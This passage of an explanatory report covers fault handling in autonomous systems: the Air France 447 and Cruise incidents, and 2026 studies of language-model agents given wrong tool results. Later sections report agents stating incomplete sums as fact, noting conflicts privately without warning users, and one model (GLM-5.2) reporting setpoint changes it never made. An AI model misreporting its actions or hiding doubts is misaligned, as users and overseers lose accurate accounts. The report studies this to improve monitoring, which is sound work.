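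The method depends on the networks that use a broken sensor becoming less confident. A simple majority vote would often follow the broken sensor, because if five networks each receive data from half the sensors, there is a 50% chance that most of them use the broken one. With two broken sensors, there is a 24% chance that every network uses at least one of them. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested that case, nor have they tested the method on a physical robot. If only some sensors register a real change, the networks without those sensors may also stay confident and train the others to ignore it.

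### An order for the checks

An agent should start with simple checks that don't depend on the prediction in dispute. Tolker-Nielsen recommended that lander software check whether an altitude is negative and whether it has changed from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. Either test would have exposed Schiaparelli's wrong estimate before the parachute came off, though the software would also have needed a safe alternative. The inquiry suggested using the radar to work out the capsule's tilt. A map of ground heights along the route would have let ispace's lander predict the jump at the crater rim.

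When these checks are inconclusive, the agent can try an active test if it has time and the test is safe. The best test is an action that should produce clearly different readings depending on which explanation is true. For example, a robot that suspects its gyroscope is faulty can stand still and check whether the gyroscope still reports a turn.

If the cause is still unclear, the agent should keep both explanations open while it decides how to act. It can run one estimate with the suspect sensor and another without it, and keep checking both against new evidence. On ispace's lander, the estimate with the altimeter would have been about 5 km, and the one without it zero. The lander was descending at 1 metre a second, so if the estimate of zero had been right, it would have touched the ground almost at once. Every further minute without contact would have been evidence for the altimeter.

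## Acting while the readings are in doubt

An agent that can't yet tell whether a sensor has failed or the world has changed still has to act, because the process it controls, such as a filling tank or an aircraft in flight, doesn't stop. It can respond in several ways, but each relies on a particular piece of knowledge that the fault may have removed.

### Seven responses and what they assume

| Response | On the tank, with a suspect level sensor | What it assumes |
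|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value for a limited time | Act on the last trusted reading for up to eight minutes | The agent knows when the readings were last good and how fast the level can change |
| Switch to a substitute estimate | Calculate the level from the inflow | The substitute doesn't share the fault and began from a correct level |
| Narrow the permitted actions | Stop filling at a reading of 250 cm instead of 280 cm | The sensor reads less than 50 cm too low |
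| Gather information | Send someone with a dipstick | There is time, and the new measurement is independent |
| Move to a safe state | Close the inlet valve | The valve works, and closing it is safe in the present circumstances |
| Hand over to a person | Give an operator control of the valve | The operator is available and has the information, skill and time to do better |
| Stop | Send no more commands | The process is safe when left alone |

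Stopping and moving to a safe state can have opposite results. If an agent filling a tank stops sending commands while the inlet valve is open, the tank overflows. To prevent this, the agent has to command the valve to close.

The agent can also combine responses. With the tank, it could halve the inflow at once, which doubles the time left to respond. It could then send someone to measure the level, and close the valve itself if no answer comes in time. Each temporary response needs a condition for ending it. On Qantas flight 72, the hold ended after a fixed time, whether or not the new reading was sound.

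### When a check is worth its cost

Gathering information costs time or money. An agent should pay for a check when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its present belief is wrong, L is the loss that the check would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. With a 2% chance of error, a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5, the check is worth 20, so the agent gains 15 on average by making it. At that cost, checking pays whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%.

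This version of the rule assumes that the check always finds the error and that the agent then acts differently. Even an accurate check has no value if its result couldn't change the agent's decision.

Irreversible actions deserve more checking because a mistake incurs the full loss. Suppose the agent could undo its mistake at a loss of 50, and would notice the mistake before it did further harm. The check would then save an average of only 1 (2% of 50), and the agent would do better to act first and correct any error later. If nobody can undo the action, as with releasing a lander's parachute, the check again saves an average of 20.

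Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check finds a share d of errors, but also raises a false alarm in a share f of the cases where nothing is wrong, and each false alarm costs F. Its net value is

pdL − (1 − p)fF − c.

If the check finds 80% of errors, has a 5% false-alarm rate and each false alarm costs 100, the net value in the example is 16 − 4.9 − 5 = 6.1. If a false alarm costs 250, the net value is −1.25 and the agent should not check. A check that relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent may find almost none of the errors.

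When waiting is dangerous, c should include the harm from delay. If each minute of delay adds 3, a ten-minute check raises c from 5 to 35, more than the 20 the check is worth. A two-minute check raises c only to 11, so it is still worthwhile. Sometimes the agent can make waiting less harmful first. For example, once it has closed the tank's valve, it can spend an hour on the measurement, though the delivery will be late.

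The value of p is the hardest to estimate. A silent fault leaves the agent confident, so an agent that calculates p from its own confidence will skip the check when it most needs one. For irreversible actions that could do serious harm, it is safer for designers to require the check.

### Air France 447: handing over without the missing reading

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. During the night, ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the control system responded as designed. It rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested outside the cockpit. The final report by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives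 the sequence in universal time.

| Time | What happened | Recorded or displayed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected. The copilot who took the controls made a nose-up input | The left display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds | Unreliable |
| 2:10:36 | The aircraft had climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet | The left display was valid again, at 223 knots |
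| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning began. The copilot flying selected maximum thrust and kept making nose-up inputs | The standby display was still wrong |
| About 2:11:06 | The aircraft was near the top of its climb, at about 38,000 feet | All three displays agreed, at 185 knots |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | All recorded speeds became invalid, and the stall warning stopped |
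| 2:14:28 | The recordings ended. Everyone on board died | |

The autopilot disconnected because the computers no longer had reliable speed data, but the pilots didn't have any either. The same loss of data had removed protections that could have helped them fly by hand. The crew therefore took over a task that had become harder, without the data that had made it manageable.

Even without reliable airspeed readings, the pilots could have held the attitude and thrust they had before the disconnection, when the aircraft was cruising with its nose about 2.5° up. This would probably have kept the speed near its previous value for the minute that the displays disagreed. Instead, the pitch rose to 11° within ten seconds of the announcement that the speeds were lost, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which both had practised in a simulator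 within the previous six months, but not at high altitude.

The stall warning later became misleading too. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the wings were by then meeting the air at an angle of more than 40°. When the copilot who was flying pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Pushing the nose down was correct, but the pilots could easily have taken the renewed warning as a sign that it was a mistake.

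An agent that hands over control should tell the person which readings have failed, which still work and what action is safe for the next minute. On flight 447, the crew had to work this out from separate warnings, which one copilot read out in a disorganised way while the other struggled to control the aircraft. The original fault cleared in about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling or close to it.

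### Cruise: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong circumstances

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

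1. The taxi lost consistent track of the woman after the first collision. It began to brake a quarter of a second before reaching her and struck her at 18.6 miles an hour.
2. To decide where the impact had occurred, its software used the last tracked position of the object it had hit. She was mostly hidden from the relevant laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg. The software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car.
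3. For a side impact, the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have been an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position.
5. The taxi came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour.
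6. Her body resisted the motion and one wheel turned faster than the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another collision. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The collision made that uncertain, since the sensors could barely detect a person so close to the bodywork. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not recognise or track them.

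Cruise graded malfunctions by how well a car could still drive. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the next, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned for repair. At more serious levels, it had to pull over, slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, or stop quickly in its lane. Just before the crash, this car was in none of the degraded states, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed. The car could still drive but had lost track of the woman, which the grading scheme did not measure.

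Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have waited for a person to look before pulling over. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the pullover was already under way. Koopman also objects to the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the goal of such a manoeuvre, because it means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. He thinks no car should move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

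Waiting can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have influenced the design. But the rule for checks still favors waiting here. If dragging a person is a million times worse than blocking a lane for a minute, a one-minute wait is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds one in a million. The chance was far higher than that, because the car had just hit something that its own software treated as a possible pedestrian.

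In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as a car trying to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

### Waymo: too many cars asking at once

Two years later, driverless taxis in the same city did wait for human advice, and some waited long enough to add to congestion during a power cut. The cut, on 20 December 2025, darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs the taxis, explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also ask remote staff to confirm that it had understood the situation, and the outage caused a sudden surge of these requests, which created a backlog. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

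A small staff can support a large fleet only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and usually receive 20. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait ten minutes behind 600 others. By then, the readings that prompted it may be out of date. Like a fault that disables several sensors together, the power cut affects many cars at once, and it uses up the spare staff capacity that they all rely on.

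Waiting was also less safe than it would have been for a single car, because several hesitant taxis at a junction can block traffic that must move before the others can leave. Most of the cars lacked the same piece of information, that the power was out across the area, so one message could have answered many of the requests. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car would still need a safe action to take if no reply comes, and the right action depends on where the car is.

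### Language models that propose repairs to a plant

When a fault develops in a chemical plant, operators often have minutes in which to find a response that avoids a shutdown. Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have tested language models as a source of proposals. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out the basic design:

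1. A monitoring program detects a fault and describes it.
2. Other software retrieves the relevant facts about the plant, such as which valve feeds which tank and what the operating limits are.
3. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format. It can't operate the plant directly.
4. A separate checker accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the checker rejects it, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, an ordinary safety system takes over.

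The checker can be a set of rules or a simulator. Rules can quickly confirm that a named valve exists and that the plant is allowed to move from its present mode to the proposed one, but not that the action will work. For example, a temperature target may be within its permitted range but unreachable because the cooling is already at full power. A simulator can detect this by copying the plant's present state, applying the action and calculating the result, but it takes longer.

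In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the design on two simulated plants, using two small OpenAI models. The first plant filled and emptied four connected tanks. The second was a single-vessel chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, where success required a proposal that passed the checker within the retry limit. The table gives successes out of ten for each fault.

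| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: reduced heat transfer | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

For the tanks, the paper reports totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, but the results for the listed faults add up to 50 out of 50 and 41 out of 50. The extra ten successes for each model may come from the fault-free trials that the researchers ran beforehand.

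With the sensor fault, GPT-4o-mini often sent liquid through a bypass when the normal route still worked. Having a checker reject bad proposals helped little, because the model still had to find a good one. Only a third of the runs that needed a correction recovered with the sensor fault, and none did with the stuck cooling valve. These agents also had an easier task than a real operator, because the monitoring program identified the fault for them.

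### Does the checker help?

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on a larger simulated plant, a reactor that feeds a distillation column. Each of the 20 scenarios had up to three faults, including failed pumps, leaks, lost cooling and a pressure sensor that read too low. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20. The table shows the number of stops with an agent.

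| Model | No check | Second opinion from the same model | Simulator | Rules | Rules and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the others, it normally made one decision per fault and made another only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure. With this limit, the three more capable models did about as well without a checker as with one. The checker made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, perhaps because it had more chances to do harm, but the two setups also diagnosed faults differently.

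In one case, a drum that collected liquid from the top of the column was leaking. Without the simulator's check, the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster and stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. With it, the agent reduced the plant's throughput instead and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

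The rules may have helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, mainly by prompting it to act rather than by rejecting bad ideas. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing when unchecked, but with the rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. It may have acted because the rules required it to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons. Each combination of model, checker and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

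In the four scenarios where the plant lost condenser cooling, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep it within its limits. The right response was to pass the problem on, but an agent judged only on keeping the plant running would have no reason to do so.

The experiments also didn't count the time the agent spent deciding, because the simulated plant paused while it did so. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant had 6.9 minutes before it stopped. Detecting such a failure took about two minutes in a separate test, which leaves about 4.9 minutes. With the simulator as checker, GPT-5 nano took about two minutes to decide. Qwen3 8B averaged 5.6 minutes and Mistral 7B averaged 6.8 minutes on the researchers' hardware, so a correct repair from either would have come too late in a running plant.

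### If the checker reads the same faulty sensor

None of these experiments tested a checker that relied on the wrong reading. In the distillation study, the simulator began from an exact copy of the plant's true state, even when the agent's pressure sensor was wrong. The automatic safety system also used true values. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they did not test errors in the estimated state.

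The pressure fault shows why the safety system should not share the controller's sensor. The controller normally held the reactor at 3.0 bar, but its sensor read 1.2 bar too low, so bringing the reading to 3.0 bar would raise the true pressure to 4.2 bar. The safety system was set to intervene first at 4.0 bar, so with an accurate reading it would act before the pressure reached 4.2 bar. With the faulty sensor, it would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar.

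A simulator has the same weakness. Suppose the tank's level sensor is stuck at 240 cm, the true level is 290 cm, and the agent proposes filling for another 15 minutes. A simulator that starts from the sensor's reading predicts 255 cm, so the plan passes, but the tank overflows after ten minutes. A rule against filling above 280 cm also fails to stop the plan, as does a second language model given the same reading. The rules in the distillation study require evidence from a trusted record, but that record is built from the plant's current measurements. They also require the agent to verify the measurement before changing a target, which helps only if the agent checks it with a different instrument.

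Comparing an action's outcome with the predicted outcome gives some protection. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends this for actions that unfold slowly. In the tank example, the reading would stay at 240 cm when the simulator predicted a rise, so the agent could stop filling within minutes. But the comparison can't reveal a constant bias.

The checker therefore needs at least one estimate that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. For the tank, the level calculated from the inflow is 290 cm. Until the agent can tell which figure is right, the checker can simulate each action from both levels and approve only those that are safe in both cases. Filling for another 15 minutes is safe from 240 cm but not from 290 cm, while closing the valve is safe from either.

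## How language-model agents handle wrong tool results

In the experiments on chemical plants, a monitoring program identified the fault for the language model. Most agents receive only a number, a list or a page of text, and have to judge from its content whether to trust it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents notice a wrong result, what they tell the user, and which remedies help.

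### Wrong values without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The six were an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

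In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four fault types produced an error message, because the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, or the tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. The fourth produced a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

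In 1,694 trials, agents remarked on a possible problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases with no fault, so some apparent detections were probably coincidences. If coincidental remarks are equally common with and without a fault, agents noticed about 88% of the error messages and 44% of the wrong values.

The wrong values barely changed what the agents did to the environment. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. But this comparison leaves out what the agent told the user, which is how a wrong value causes harm when the agent only reads it.

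### A total from half the rows

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They planned one of nine kinds of fault in each of 2,100 runs and graded the agents' final answers against the truth.

| Model | False answer stated as fact | Correct | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
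| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended without a stated result and 15.3% with a false one. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a false answer. Some of these partial-data runs lost no data, for example because the result had only one row, so the false-answer rate among runs that did lose data could be as high as 56%.

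In one example, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows and gave no error message. The rows were genuine and the agent added them correctly, but it reported their sum, 32,000, as the total across all rows. The correct total was 48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data immediately, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. They call that answer a fabrication, although an agent that adds up incomplete data hasn't invented anything.

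To confirm that the content of the result caused the false answers, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, in 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message denying access.

In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would probably not have helped, because the fault damaged the data every time. A better check would compare the number of rows received with a count from another source.

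### Overreliance or sensible trust

An agent that believes a wrong result may still be acting sensibly, because tools exist to supply what the model doesn't know. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tried to separate sensible trust from overreliance. They tested 14 models with three tools:

- a web search, for 418 factual questions;
- a sub-agent, meaning another language model that summarised documents for the agent;
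- a program that ran code, for 300 arithmetic problems.

The tools returned results in which plausible errors replaced the correct content. Search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The code tool multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor of up to 2, and in half the problems it also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs with wrong tool content in which the agent put that content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts, so it measures how often the tool made the agent's answer worse.

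| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate measures harm, but an agent with good judgement can still have a high one. Suppose a model's memory is right on 90% of questions, a search engine is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the search engine about 68% of the time. An agent that can only choose between the two should therefore always follow the search engine, which would give it an override rate of 100%.

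In the search test, a language model rewrote the relevant results, replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. An agent therefore saw several apparently independent sources agree on the wrong answer, and searching again usually returned more results that supported it.

In another test, agents answered four-choice questions about long documents they had not read, and the sub-agent reported on those documents. The override rate was 91.9%, but without the report the agents answered only 40% of the questions correctly, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. An agent should give up such guesses when it receives a report.

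Errors that a careful agent would reject are better evidence of overreliance. When search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents abandoned a correct answer in 6.6% of cases. When the code tool's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, they did so in 22.7%. The tool multiplied every number by the same factor, so agents could have detected the fault with an active test as simple as asking it to print the number 1.

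Out-of-date memory doesn't explain the search results either, since the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

### Results for stronger models

Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions, with one attempt each.

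| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5–50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6–54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6–54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8–46.8% |

Both rates are below the averages for the original 14 models, but the questions and the number of attempts differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The intervals are too wide to rank the four models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models.

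OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which testers removed the images from questions about charts to see whether the model would answer anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer in 34.1% of cases, and its successor GPT-5.2 Thinking in 54%. When the prompt also demanded a strict format, the rates were 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

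OpenAI attributes part of this increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer". Such a format has no way to indicate a missing image, so it needs a separate value for "unknown", as an alarm panel does. But the rate also rose when the requirements were lenient, so the format doesn't explain the whole increase.

The newer model did as well or better on two other measures. When every call to a browsing tool returned an error, both models gave deceptive answers about 9% of the time. In a sample of real use, the share of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7% with the older model to 1.6% with the newer one. That category includes overconfidence and other problems as well as false statements about what a tool returned.

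### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

Agents sometimes recognise a wrong result and pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong number from the code tool. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%, but its final answer never warned the user. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of runs and the correct value in 64%, but its final answer warned the user in only 7%.

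Across all 14 models, 4.2% of final answers that contained the wrong content also included a warning to the user. Two-thirds of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

In arithmetic tasks, six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the same number appeared in the user's message. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which told the models to use the tool when they had one.

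Unspoken doubts may also explain why studies disagree about reasoning models. Kraishan found that reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models in the same families. That gap was largest and clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than the ordinary models and recovered about as often.

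In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions, with all three tools. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out reasoning before each action, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Kraishan counts a problem as noticed only if the agent mentions it after the tool call. A reasoning model that noticed the problem and changed its plan without comment would count as having missed it. Unreported noticing of this kind would fit all three sets of results, but nobody has tested for it directly.

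### Reports of actions that never happened

An agent can also be the source of the wrong information. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change settings on a real air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The researchers introduced no faults. In each of 14 runs, the agent had to bring the temperature or the dew point into a target range by changing a single setpoint. Every command went through a separate safety program, which checked it against fixed limits, wrote the value to the plant, read it back and logged the outcome.

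The agents succeeded in 12 of the 14 runs, but their reports were unreliable. In one temperature run, the model GLM-5.2 issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes in that time. For four of them, it quoted values it had supposedly read back from the plant. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

The setpoint reading was correct, and the agent's record of its own actions was false. An agent that finds such a conflict should therefore consider that it may never have taken the action, as well as that the sensor may be broken or the world may have changed. Here, the agent could have found out immediately by checking the safety program's log. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made.

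Joo and Kim compared every factual claim in the agents' messages with the evidence the agent had at that point. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims were unsupported, many of them in messages it wrote without calling any tool. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which ran only the dew-point task, read the plant's data before every message, and 4% to 19% of its claims were unsupported.

In two further GLM-5.2 runs, the software included the current readings in every prompt and prompted the model again whenever it answered without calling a tool. The share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures. The two runs were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

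The software around a model can also cause false reports. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 models, most of them well behind current ones. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having run any tool in up to 42.5% of runs. This happened largely because the models could write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. The software could instead have rejected any final answer that came with an unfinished call.

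### When an instruction to check helps

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to check its tool results. Kraishan added a line to the prompts of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they detected barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Yang and colleagues tested three more specific instructions on six models:

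- **Compare.** Identify the claim or number on which the answer depends, and compare it with what you already know and with the limits set by the task.
- **Verify.** If the result conflicts with these, carry out one substantially different check instead of repeating the same call.
- **Disclose.** If the evidence conflicts, tell the user about both sides and explain which one you used.

The table shows the average change in percentage points. The last two columns show how each instruction affected accuracy when the tool's results were correct. With the code tool, accuracy hardly changed.

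| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code | Accuracy, search | Accuracy, sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 | −3.3 | −4.5 |
| Verify | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.8 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| Disclose | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The comparing instruction reduced adoption of wrong results most with search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents doubt correct results. The verifying instruction did not have this side effect, but its benefit was modest, since agents given it still adopted about 70% of the wrong search results. Its effect also varied by model. With the code tool, it lowered GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate by 29 points but did not change Gemma 4 31B's.

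The failure of Kraishan's added line is compatible with these gains. That experiment had fewer than 100 wrong-value trials with the line and a similar number without it, so chance alone could have moved the result by roughly 14 points in either direction, which could easily have hidden an improvement of 4 to 10 points.

The experiments differed in other ways. Kraishan's instruction asked for a check without saying what to compare the result with or what to do about a conflict. Kraishan tested it on a single model family and counted mentioning the problem as success, while Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer. Nobody has tried both kinds of instruction on the same models and tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

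All such instructions depend on the agent having an expectation to compare the result with. A model can estimate the result of a multiplication, but not a company's revenue. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with most of the drop in cases where the tool returned an explicit error. With partial data, the rate stayed at about 40%, because agents that don't know data are missing can't report it.

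Verification might work better in practice, where a second source may be right. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, further calls to the same tool generally returned the same error, so agents could find the truth only from their own knowledge or reasoning.

### Labels, training and internal signals

Labeling every wrong search result as low-reliability reduced adoption by only 4 points, even when the prompt told the models to consider the label. A provider would also need to know which results were unreliable to label them.

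Training had mixed effects. When Yang and colleagues trained three models to prefer responses that resisted a wrong tool result, the rate at which the models adopted wrong results fell by 1 to 5 points. Training one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of successful tool use raised that rate by 12 points and lowered the model's accuracy with correct results by 11 points.

The models' internal activity could distinguish wrong results from correct ones even when the models accepted both. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell correct code results from wrong ones in runs where the model had accepted the result. Its AUROC was at least 0.993 for each of three models. The researchers then altered the activity to strengthen the signal of a wrong result. On 100 problems, a weak alteration reduced the adoption rate of Qwen3-30B from 58% to 45%. The strongest alteration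 reduced it to 3%, but also reduced accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%.

### Checking answers with code

Ordinary code can test some answers without relying on the agent's judgement. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines such tests with a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

1. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it a correction, up to five times per run.
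2. When the agent submits an answer that is a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. If the figures differ, the monitor challenges the answer.
3. For other answers, code extracts the main values and challenges the answer if none of them appears in any tool result. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. For the remaining answers, a language model checks only whether the agent has answered the question asked.

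After a challenge, the agent can revise its answer once. A mistaken challenge does limited harm because the agent can resubmit its correct answer.

| | Correct | False answer | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the last check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

Most of the gain in correct answers remained without the last check. That gain can't all be attributed to the code, however, because the supervising model was stronger than any of the agents and may have guided some of them to the right answer. The supervision also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

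An earlier version used a language model to decide whether each answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 challenges, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. It could not judge reliably because it didn't know the right answer either.

A monitor can also reduce false answers simply by blocking answers. Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that worked mainly this way, and it did no better than withholding answers at random. With the monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues, correct answers became more common and runs without an answer became rarer, so it did more than block answers.

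The full monitor was much less effective against silent ingestion, reducing false answers with partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because no error had appeared. The false revenue total of 32,000 would also pass the recalculation, since it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A plant simulator that starts from a faulty sensor's reading has the same weakness.

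A tool can return accurate data about the wrong thing. Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester, so that the tool returned a valid result for the wrong city. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. An answer that gave Manchester's temperature as London's would pass a test that only checks whether the reported temperature appears in the tool results. Software can catch this fault by comparing the call the agent wrote with the call the tool carried out.

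### Telling the agent what is known about its instruments

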